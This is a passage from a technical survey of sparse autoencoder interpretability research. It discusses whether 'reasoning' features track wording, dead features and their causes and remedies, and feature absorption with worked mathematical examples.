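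Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the tests and gave the verdicts, so any mistake it makes about what counts as reasoning affects every stage. Running the same procedure on features that everyone agrees are genuine, perhaps for a simpler concept, would show whether they pass. Ma and colleagues report no such check. Without one, we don't know how much the count of zero genuine features is due to the features themselves and how much to a test that almost nothing could pass.

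The standard also groups very different failures together. According to Gemini's description, one feature responds to sequences of steps, both in arithmetic and in painting a room. This isn't reasoning in general, but it is more than a matter of wording, and a researcher might reasonably call it a concept. The standard still counts the feature as a confound, just as it does a feature for the exact phrase "First, I need to".

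Cutting the texts to their first 64 tokens probably made the selection favor features for stock phrases, because model-written solutions tend to open with a statement of the plan.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that are supposed to mean one thing. They leave open that a feature could respond to both wording and reasoning, or that the model could represent reasoning across many features or nonlinearly. Their results are strong evidence that a high contrastive score doesn't justify labeling a feature "reasoning", but much weaker evidence about whether the model represents reasoning at all.

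### Why sparsity might favour the phrase

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why an SAE would keep a recurring phrase and lose the rest. They model the activation vector on a reasoning text as

```
h = a·v₁ + b·g
```

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as a stock phrase, and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains all k directions, perpendicular to one another, so no direction is missing.

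The features' values z then minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values in z. Since the directions are perpendicular, each value can be calculated separately. The solution moves every coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to exactly zero if its absolute value is less than λ/2.

With a = 1, b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9. The varied part starts with the same average squared length as the cue. If it is spread over 900 directions, though, a typical coordinate is 1/√900, or about 0.03. Coordinates below 0.1 become zero, so nearly all of the varied part disappears.

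The theorem puts a limit on how much of it survives, measured as the expected squared length (the "energy") of the features' values:

```
retained energy ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u,   where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)
```

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives even smaller numbers:

| Directions in the varied part | u | Upper bound | Exact value |
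|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A similar result holds for TopK, except that Ma and colleagues rank coordinates by absolute size, so large negative ones count too. TopK keeps the cue if it is among the K largest coordinates, but K features can't cover hundreds of equally important directions. With K = 10 and 900 directions, at most 19% of the varied energy remains on average.

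The mathematics is correct, but it applies to reasoning only if the varied part is spread evenly over hundreds of directions at once, which the argument assumes without showing. SAEs are built on the opposite assumption, that each text involves only a few of many possible concepts. If one solution strongly uses a direction for proof by contradiction and another a direction for counting cases, each text has a few large coordinates and the SAE can keep them. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylised and say that it doesn't fully describe how SAEs train.

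The experiments can't settle this either. Features for stock phrases would top a contrastive ranking even if the SAE had good features for reasoning, because the two sets of texts differ so much in wording. To test the theorem, we would have to show that the SAE loses information about reasoning that was present in the activation vector.

In the theorem, the varied part disappears because it has too many dimensions, even with an ideal dictionary and no competing feature. This is a separate problem from feature absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one.

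### A small steering test

If a feature carries the model's reasoning, amplifying it might change how well the model solves problems. Ma and colleagues tested this with the three highest-ranked features at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. They added each feature's decoder direction to the activations, scaled to twice the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning texts, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions).

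| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes this as "minimal changes", which is wrong for two of the three features. Feature 1053 cut accuracy on GPQA by almost two thirds, to well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Such a low score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. The AIME results are less informative because there are so few problems. A drop from 26.7% to 10% means three correct answers instead of eight.

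Neither result is much evidence of whether the features represent reasoning. Adding a large vector in any direction can disrupt a model, and the test doesn't include random vectors of the same size for comparison. Ma and colleagues treat the test as supplementary and say that steering performance doesn't reliably indicate what a feature encodes.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report better results in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, where amplifying their reasoning features raised performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the reasoning traces 20.5% longer. Ma and colleagues used an SAE from the same group for the DeepSeek model and found that 77% of its top candidates on the mathematics solutions responded to inserted tokens. But Ma and colleagues chose the candidates with their own ranking, so this isn't direct evidence against the features that Galichin and colleagues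 steered.

A feature that tracks wording could also produce gains like these. Suppose it responds to "wait", a word that reasoning models often write before checking a step. Steering with the feature makes the model write "wait" more often, which makes it more likely to go back and check. The answers improve, even though the feature may represent only the word.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first selects features that promote keywords typical of a reasoning strategy, which eliminates over 99% of the dictionary, and then ranks the remaining features by how well they control the model. Using these features to redirect a model from wrong lines of reasoning raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the features are useful for control, but it can't also be evidence that they are independent of wording, because the selection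 begins with keywords.

### Answerability across five datasets

Constructed counterexamples leave open how a feature behaves when the form of a concept changes in more ordinary ways. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied this for answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used SAEs with about 131,000 features on two layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, and five datasets:

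- SQuAD pairs passages with questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer.
- IDK contains questions in a similar style.
- BoolQ_3L contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- An equation dataset gives values for some variables and asks for a result, which may involve a variable without a value.
- A celebrity dataset asks for the age of a named person, who may or may not be famous.

The last two are especially useful for separating concept from wording. An answerable and an unanswerable celebrity question can be identical except for the name, so no stock phrase distinguishes them.

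Heindrich and colleagues selected features on 2,000 SQuAD examples, using the activation on the last token, and fitted only a scale and an offset for each feature. They trained ordinary probes on the same examples. At layer 31, the best features reached about 0.8 accuracy on SQuAD, and the probes reached about 0.9. The probes have an advantage because they can adjust a weight for every dimension of the activation vector.

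Performance on the other datasets varied widely. Several features and the probe did well on the equations, a few features matched the probe on IDK, and some features did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ_3L. The abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* gives the range as almost random to better than the probes. Selecting on BoolQ_3L made transfer considerably worse, perhaps because its unanswerable examples were made by combining passages and questions from different examples, which is only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

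For both SAE features and probes, a good score on one dataset is a poor predictor of the score on another, so these results don't show that SAE features generalise worse than probes. A researcher who had only SQuAD could not reliably identify the features that also work on celebrities. Picking the best feature for each dataset after looking at all of them makes transfer look better than it would be in practice.

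Sometimes a suitable feature existed, but the search on SQuAD missed it. At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found good features for BoolQ_3L, the equations and the celebrities when they searched on those datasets, but these differed from the features they had found on SQuAD. Combining several SQuAD features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best individual feature on the other datasets.

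One explanation is that the SAE splits answerability into several narrower features, which Heindrich and colleagues consider likely. Another is that the model has no general concept of answerability and uses different information for a missing variable than for an unknown actor. The probe's failure on the celebrity questions makes this second explanation harder to dismiss, because the probe doesn't depend on the SAE's dictionary. Either way, "the answerability feature" would be a misleading label for a feature tested only on SQuAD.

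### Labels from the strongest activations

A label based only on a feature's strongest activations can't show whether the feature tracks a concept or its usual wording. Suppose a feature responds to the phrase "First, I need to", and 95% of the passages with this phrase also contain reasoning. If the phrase activates the feature equally whether or not the passage contains reasoning, the top 20 passages will all contain reasoning about 36% of the time, and will otherwise usually include only one or two exceptions. A reader could easily label the feature "planning how to solve a problem" and treat the exceptions as noise. If the passages come from a reasoning dataset, there may be no exceptions.

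Testing the label on random passages helps less than one might expect. In the earlier corpus of 1,000 passages, the phrase occurs in 30 of the 40 reasoning passages and in 2 others. The label "reasoning" is wrong, but it correctly predicts whether the feature is active on 988 of the 1,000 passages, and the correlation between prediction and activation is 0.83. Most of the correct predictions are for the 958 passages that contain neither reasoning nor the phrase.

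A better way to test a label is to look for cases where it is likely to fail. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi applied this idea to feature labels in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025). For the label "reasoning", the informative passages are those that have the phrase without the reasoning or the reasoning without the phrase. If a researcher tests 50 passages from each of the four cells in the table at the start of this section, the feature is active on the 100 that contain the phrase. Half of those contain reasoning, as do half of the other 100, so the correlation between the feature's activity and reasoning drops from 0.83 to zero. The label "contains the phrase" is correct for all 200 passages.

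The replacement label also needs testing. Gemini's new label for one feature was a fixed set of words that includes "birds", "eggs", "interface" and "tax". Its supporting passages pack many words from the set into a few odd sentences, so high activation shows that some of the words matter, but not which ones or whether they would activate the feature in normal prose. Testing the words separately in ordinary sentences would show whether the new label is better than the old one.

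## Why do some features never activate?

Many SAEs contain dead features, which activate on nothing in a large sample. Simon and colleagues trace these to the way SAE training starts, which is a more plausible explanation than that they are concepts the language model has learned but doesn't use. With identical settings, they found that almost no features were dead on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. If dead features were unused concepts, AlphaFold3 would need to have far more of them than GPT-2, which seems unlikely.

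### Why a dead feature can't move

Training adjusts each parameter of the SAE according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Feature C in the toy example had a pre-activation of −2.2. If a slightly different encoder direction raised this to −2.1, C's value in z would still be zero, so the reconstruction, the sparsity penalty and the loss would stay the same. The gradient for C's encoder direction is therefore zero. So is the gradient for its decoder direction, because the decoder multiplies that direction by C's value. If this happens on every token, training never changes C's own weights.

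C can still revive if the offset b changes, because all features share b and it affects C's pre-activation. In a TopK SAE, a feature can also become active because other features' pre-activations fall.

### Dead before the first training step

Simon and colleagues found that in the worst cases most features are dead before training begins, contrary to their initial hypothesis that something goes wrong during training.

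At that point the encoder directions are random vectors of length 1, and both b and b_enc are zero. If w is a feature's encoder direction and μ is the average activation vector over many tokens, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

```
w·x  =  w·μ  +  w·(x − μ)
        shift    signal
```

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The shift is the same for every token, so only the signal can change with the text.

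Suppose the activation vector has 512 entries. The first is 1,000 on every token, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the first entry of w is +0.01, the shift is +10. The signal rarely exceeds 3 in either direction, so the feature is active on every token. If the first entry of w is −0.01, the shift is −10 and the feature is dead. The entries of a random direction in 512 dimensions typically have a size of about 0.04, so a typical shift is even larger, at about 44.

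Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

```
γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖
```

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry of the activation vector, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. For random encoder directions, γ is the ratio of a typical shift to a typical signal. In the example it is 1,000/√511, or about 44.

How many features die at a given γ? Assume that the signals follow a normal distribution and that the researcher checks 100,000 tokens. The largest signal will then be about C = 4.26 standard deviations, because a normal variable exceeds this value once in 100,000 draws. With ReLU, a feature is dead if its shift is so negative that even the largest signal can't lift the pre-activation above zero. With TopK, the feature also has to rank among the k largest of n pre-activations. When γ is large, the shifts practically determine this ranking, so nearly the same k features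 win on every token. The expected shares of dead features are

```
ReLU:  Φ(−C/γ)
TopK:  Φ(t_k − C/γ),   where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)
```

Here Φ(u) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below u. For k = 64 and 8,192 features, t_k is 2.42, which gives:

| γ | Dead with ReLU | Dead with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

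The ReLU share can't exceed 50%, because about half of the random directions have a positive shift. The TopK column already includes the features with permanently negative pre-activations, so adding the two columns would count those features twice.

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of dead features before training in 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both put the combinations in the same order, was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. This is impressive, since they fitted nothing to the data. The ReLU formula overestimates deaths when signals have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations, large enough to activate features that the formula counts as dead.

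The evidence for language models is more limited. They account for only 87 of the 454 combinations, all from five small models (GPT-2, two versions of Pythia and two of ModernBERT). The other models process images, proteins or DNA.

### Subtracting the average

If the shift causes dead features, removing it should prevent them. Mean-centring removes it by initialising b to the average activation vector instead of zero. This reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Since only the offset changed, this is good evidence that the shift was the cause.

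An SAE can also learn b during training, but very slowly when γ is high. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on synthetic activations, features that had only lost the TopK competition at γ = 20 revived within about 200,000 steps, as the active features shrank. Features with permanently negative pre-activations revived only as b approached μ, and none revived when b was frozen. At γ of 30 or more, b had moved only 50–70% of the way to μ after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the features were still dead. One reason is that a large input amplifies the effect of a small change to an encoder weight but not of a change to b. Some active features therefore learn to reconstruct the average first, which leaves little error for b to correct.

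Centring did not eliminate dead features in every model Simon and colleagues tested, although the lay summary on the conference page says it did. The paper reports that on Evo1, a model of DNA, 73% of features were dead at the start of training even with centring, and about 58% were dead at the end. Four of the 4,096 directions in Evo1's activations hold 99% of the variance, so TopK selects the features aligned with them on nearly every input. Rescaling all directions to equal variance eliminated the initial deaths.

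The choice of average to subtract from the activations can also affect how many features are dead at the start of training. In ModernBERT, a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors, which pull the mean away from the typical token. Subtracting the mean in one layer raised the share of dead features at the start from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median instead, which a few extreme tokens hardly affect, reduced the share to zero.

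Simon and colleagues report training SAEs without dead features for all the language models in their suite. The training experiments covered one middle layer each of GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, so the result is little evidence about SAEs for much larger models. But it shows that dead features aren't inevitable in SAEs trained on language models.

Features that are active at the start can also die during training. A mean-centred ReLU SAE on an image model started with no dead features, but under the strongest sparsity penalty about 80% were dead by the end. A learning rate that is too high can also kill features, because a single large update can push a feature's pre-activations below zero on every input.

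### Attempts to revive dead features

The oldest remedy is resampling. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) periodically reset the encoder directions of long-inactive features towards activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly. This gave them more features that were likely to be interpretable. But resampling restarts a feature without removing whatever made it go dead. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that more than half of the features in very large SAEs could easily be dead despite resampling.

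Anthropic's next method, ghost gradients, gives dead features the gradient they lack. It first computes the SAE's usual error in reconstructing the activation vector. It then runs the SAE again with only the dead features, replacing ReLU with an exponential function, which is positive even when the pre-activation is negative. An extra loss term trains the dead features to match the error, after their combined output is scaled to half the error's length. Anthropic got very few dead features this way, often none, but used about twice as much compute.

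Ghost gradients help much less when the negative shift is large. At a pre-activation of −10, the exponential and its slope are both about 0.00005, and Simon and colleagues suspect that the resulting gradient is too small to help. The method was also poorly understood. In February 2024, Anthropic reported that a bug in its implementation had improved the training loss, and that ghost gradients made little difference on larger models in its first experiments. By April, Anthropic had dropped both remedies because a revised training setup left less than 1% of features dead without them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs also use no separate loss for dead features.

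The third method is the AuxK loss, which Gao and colleagues introduced in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). It also asks dead features to reconstruct the remaining error, but uses only the dead features with the largest pre-activations. Leaving aside the extension to several layers in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the calculation is:

```
e = x − x̂
ê = W_dec a
L = ‖e‖² + α‖e − ê‖²
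```

Here a contains the pre-activations of the chosen dead features and zeros elsewhere. The weight α is often 1/32. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trains SAEs on Gemini text embeddings, adding this loss reduced the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216.

Many versions of AuxK set negative pre-activations to zero, so features that are negative on every token, such as those with large negative shifts, still get no gradient. On a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, whereas mean-centring kept the share near zero. According to Simon and colleagues, AuxK mainly prevents further deaths by stopping some weaker features from falling below zero when active features shrink during training. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) modifies AuxK to let through a small part of each negative value. In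 a synthetic test this restored the gradient, which makes revival possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Having fewer dead features also doesn't necessarily make a dictionary better. Rescaling the activation vectors to a common length lowered the share of dead features on ESM3 to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than one without rescaling.

### Features that almost never activate

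Some features are nearly dead. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how frequently each feature was active, they often found two groups. In one SAE, features in one group were typically active on about one token in 100,000, and those in the other on about one in 10 million. Nearly all the features in the more active group were interpretable, but almost none in the less active group were, and they judged that group to be an artifact of SAE training.

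In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model. About 60% of the SAE's 16,384 features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare features had almost identical encoder directions, and one input activated 95% of them at once, but their decoder directions had little in common. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, had a similar group with nearly the same encoder direction. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real, but he couldn't work out what it meant.

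Anthropic's explanation, from February 2024, is that these features had not learned to represent anything useful. Some of the language model's neurons are weakly active on all text, so they add a nearly constant amount to the SAE's input. Training can use this input to lower a feature's pre-activation on every token, which reduces the sparsity penalty. The same neurons are available to all these features, so their encoder directions end up similar. The mechanism resembles the shift in Simon and colleagues' account, except that here training creates the shift.

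If this is right, Nanda's two SAEs agreed because of a real regularity in the activations that wasn't a concept. Finding the same direction from several random starts therefore doesn't show that a feature represents anything. These SAEs were trained on very small models, and 60% isn't necessarily typical today.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the ultra-rare features were still dying. A feature's weights change only when it is active, so a dying feature changes more slowly as its activations become rarer. Bricken and colleagues had indeed found that longer training killed more of the ultra-rare features.

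### How large a sample?

A share of dead features means little without the size of the sample, because researchers use samples of very different sizes to decide whether a feature is dead. Simon and colleagues evaluate their features on 100,000 held-out examples. Anthropic used 2 million tokens in January 2024 and 10 million in April. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its remedy for dead features after 100 inactive training steps on GPT-2 and after 1,000 on Mistral.

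The feature from the earlier example, active on one token in ten million, would probably look dead in a sample of a million tokens. Even in a sample of ten million, the chance that it never activates is

```
(1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%
```

With 30 million tokens, the chance of missing the feature falls to 5%. This assumes that activations are independent, but a feature for a rare name may activate many times in one document and nowhere else. If activations came in bursts of 20, there would be only one burst per 200 million tokens, and a sample of 10 million tokens would miss the feature about 95% of the time.

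A feature that is inactive on 100,000 independent tokens could still plausibly be active 300 times in ten million. Simon and colleagues found that the share of dead features levels off at around 100,000 examples, so most of their dead features were probably not just rarely active. But in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, the features counted as dead were still occasionally active.

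### What can we infer about the language model?

A dead feature is not evidence that the model lacks a concept. On the protein model ESM3, an ordinary SAE with 8,192 features had good detectors for 73 of 187 biological concepts, while a mean-centred SAE with 2,048 features had them for 100. A detector counted as good if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.7. Both SAEs used the same model, so its activations contained information about at least 27 concepts for which the larger SAE had no good detector.

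A feature's failure to activate is not evidence of a hidden concept. A feature that has been dead from the start may still have its random initial decoder direction, unless a remedy for dead features has changed it. A researcher can list the output words that this direction most promotes, but with thousands of dead features, some lists will look meaningful by chance. Steering with such a direction may also change the model's output, as adding any large vector can.

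A large number of dead features can indicate a real property of the model's activations, such as a large constant offset or variance confined to a few directions. Such properties describe the geometry of the activations rather than any particular concept, and researchers can measure them without training an SAE. Dead features also reduce the dictionary's effective size. If 70% of 32,000 features are dead, only 9,600 remain to represent the activations, and some of them may have to combine several concepts.

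A feature's largest pre-activation in the sample is more informative than the fact that the feature never activated. A ReLU feature whose pre-activation never exceeds −40 is unlikely to activate on ordinary text, while one that reaches −0.1 might well activate on a larger sample or a different kind of text.

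## Why is a feature silent when its concept is present?

The best understood cause is feature absorption, in which a feature stays silent on text that contains its concept because a more specific feature already includes its direction. In a TopK SAE, a feature is also silent when k other features have larger pre-activations. In any SAE, a change in the surrounding words can leave the feature's pre-activation below the threshold. None of these causes alone shows that the language model does not represent the concept.

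### One active feature instead of two

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain absorption with the word "short". Suppose an SAE has one feature for tokens that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the decoder direction of the "short" feature also contains the "starts with S" direction, that feature can supply both concepts to the reconstruction, and the "starts with S" feature can stay at zero. Training favours this arrangement because it gives the same reconstruction with one active feature instead of two.

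The proof for a simple case takes only a few lines. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation vector is s on other words with S and s + t on "short". A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

```
Feature            Encoder direction    Decoder direction
"starts with S"    s − δt               s
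"short"            t                    t + δs
```

On other words with S, only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, and the reconstruction is s. On "short" the values are

```
"starts with S":  (s − δt)·(s + t) = 1 − δ
"short":          t·(s + t)        = 1
x̂ = (1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t
```

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the sum of the two values drops from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The sparsity penalty of a ReLU SAE grows with this sum, so training pushes δ upwards as long as "short" occurs at all.

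The proof leaves out a constraint that many SAEs impose, which fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1. Under this constraint, the direction t + s would shrink from length √2 to 1, and the value of the "short" feature would rise to √2 to compensate. The feature values would then sum to about 1.41, still less than 2.

With δ = 1, the pre-activation of the "starts with S" feature on "short" is exactly zero. It is also zero on any word that doesn't start with S and whose activation vector is perpendicular to s and t. So we can't tell from the feature's pre-activation whether its concept is absent or absorbed.

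*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction part of an SAE's training loss is directly tied to the language model's behaviour. Absorption changes the other part, the sparsity penalty, so the feature's silence on "short" reflects how the SAE keeps fewer features active.

### Partial absorption

The proof assumes that "short" never occurs without "starts with S" and that both concepts always have the same strength. Chanin and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in experiments with synthetic activation vectors built from known concepts. Their first experiment used four concepts with perpendicular directions and an SAE with four features. One general concept was present in 25% of the vectors and each of the other three in 5%.

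When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one correct feature for each. Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rarer concepts occur only together with the general one, without changing how often the rarer concept occurred. The general concept's feature became silent whenever that rarer concept was present, while the two unrelated features stayed correct. Since only the co-occurrence changed, this is strong evidence that co-occurrence causes absorption, at least in synthetic data.

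Next, they let the strength of the general concept vary a little, with these results:

| Strength of general concept | Strength of specific concept | Value of general feature | Value of specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The specific feature adds a fixed amount of the general concept, so it can't reflect changes in that concept's strength, and the general feature supplies the rest. The numbers fit the formulas above with δ = 0.78. The general feature's value is then the concept's strength minus 0.78, or zero if that is negative, and the specific feature's value is √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27. In the last row, the general feature is silent even though its concept is present at three quarters of its usual strength.

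Absorption can occur even if the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one. When it appeared alone 5% of the time, the general feature still had a value of only 0.67 when both concepts were present, compared with 1.00 when the general concept appeared alone (δ ≈ 0.33). Absorption then makes some reconstructions less accurate, because the specific concept's feature adds some of the general concept even when the specific concept appears alone.

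Absorption also appeared in an SAE with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the total number of active features across a batch of tokens. BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty, but using fewer active features for one concept leaves more of them available to reduce reconstruction error elsewhere.

### The first-letter experiment

Testing for absorption in a language model requires a concept whose presence is easy to verify, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples followed by a line such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation vector on the token "dog". They trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They defined each letter's main feature as the one whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

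Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own on the first layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. No Gemma Scope SAE had main features that matched the probes. The main features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

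In one layer-3 SAE, the main feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but was silent on "short", although the model can spell the word. A feature for "short" was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But its activation was about five times the main feature's usual activation, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

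Chanin and colleagues then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. The relative score fell by more than 6 when they removed the "short" feature, and by well under 0.5 when they removed any other feature. Removing only the part of the "short" feature that was not along the probe's direction had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the "starts with S" information in this feature.

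To count such cases automatically, they used the following procedure:

1. Find the letter's main features. There can be more than one, for example if the SAE has separate features for capital and lowercase L.
2. Collect the words on which all the main features are silent but the probe recognises the letter.
3. Estimate how much removing each active feature would lower the score of the correct letter.
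4. Count the word as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0, and the feature responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 400 words that start with S, the main feature misses 60 of them, and 20 of those 60 count as absorbed. The absorption rate is 20/400, or 5%, and the other 40 misses have no explanation yet.

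The similarity threshold excludes very little. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. The evidence for absorption therefore comes mainly from the effect of removing the feature. Chanin and colleagues use the threshold only as a quick first filter.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs tested. Larger dictionaries and fewer active features per token both increased the absorption rate. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers, but it varied widely with the first letter being detected. Training a larger SAE to get more detailed features can therefore make its general features less reliable.

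The measured absorption rates are probably too low. The procedure counts a word only if the main features are completely silent and a single other feature dominates, so it misses partial absorption and absorption by several features together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it writes its answer, and changing the activations on the word has little effect.

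A related test replaces the removal step with a calculation of how much each active feature contributes to the activation vector's projection onto the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this test to GPT-2 and counts a case as full absorption when the main features are practically zero and the largest contributor accounts for at least 40% of the projection. The test would also work in late layers, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

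Absorption can also make an intervention fail on particular words. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave by setting the correct letter's feature to zero and activating another letter's feature. In the best SAEs this worked fairly well on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would explain some of the failures, because setting an already silent feature to zero does nothing.

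### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known remedy, which is to train several dictionaries nested inside one another. The paper's SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation vector as well as possible without the rest, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720.

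Suppose the smallest dictionary, which consists of the first 2,048 features, includes "starts with S" but not "short". If the "starts with S" feature is silent on "short", this dictionary can't reconstruct any of s + t, and its squared error is 2. If the feature is active, the error is 1. Absorption still means one fewer active feature in the full dictionary, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

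Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was silent on "Lily" because another feature was specific to that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features and the same average number of active features had a feature for female names without such gaps and a separate feature for the name Sue.

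On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active features per token, absorption was significantly lower than in ordinary SAEs, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took modestly longer. This seems a good tradeoff for anyone who wants to use single features as detectors.

Nesting doesn't remove every incentive for absorption. If a general feature and a specific one first appear in the same nested dictionary, no smaller dictionary contains one without the other, so the argument above doesn't apply. Choosing the dictionary sizes at random during training reduces this problem, but Bussmann and colleagues, who tried both approaches, found that fixed sizes gave slightly better results on Gemma.

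A specific feature can also be silent because a general feature has taken over from it. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when an SAE would do better to represent "apple", "banana" and "pear" with a single feature for fruit. They call this absorption too, but Chanin and colleagues use the term for the opposite case, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one.

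In their model, each specific concept is the general direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. If k specific concepts are present at once, using a feature for each costs λk, where λ is the price of one active feature, and leaves no error. Using only the general feature costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The general feature alone is therefore at least as cheap when

```
λ + α²k ≤ λk,   or   λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)
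```

With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two specific concepts and 0.33 for four. With only one specific concept present, using the general feature alone never gives a lower loss, so the theory doesn't apply to a token that names only one fruit.

Zhang and colleagues expect the threshold to fall to α² in a Matryoshka SAE, or 0.25 in the example, however many specific concepts are present. Once the smallest dictionary has a fixed feature for fruit, each additional detail only has to improve reconstruction enough to justify activating another feature. If this is right, Matryoshka training could make general features more reliable while making some specific ones silent. The argument is heuristic, although experiments on synthetic data showed the expected shift.

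The evidence from real SAEs is indirect. Zhang and colleagues tested the predicted thresholds on held-out word families in TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m. The thresholds correlated with how general and specific directions were arranged in the decoder, at −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. The researchers had planned to score individual instances, but changed the measure after finding that family size dominated the results. The correlations support the predicted ordering of word families, but they don't explain why a particular feature is silent on a particular text.

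### Adding an adjective to a noun

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) studied silent features without first choosing a concept and its main feature. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect "yellow shovel" to activate the features for "shovel" and some for "yellow". They built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun alone and then placing compatible adjectives in front of it, up to a maximum of five. They put each phrase into "This is a …" and looked only at the features active on the noun.

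The lost-feature rate is the share of features active on a noun alone that are inactive on the same noun when adjectives precede it. If 50 features are active on "shovel" and 15 of them are inactive on "shovel" in "yellow shovel", the rate is 30%.

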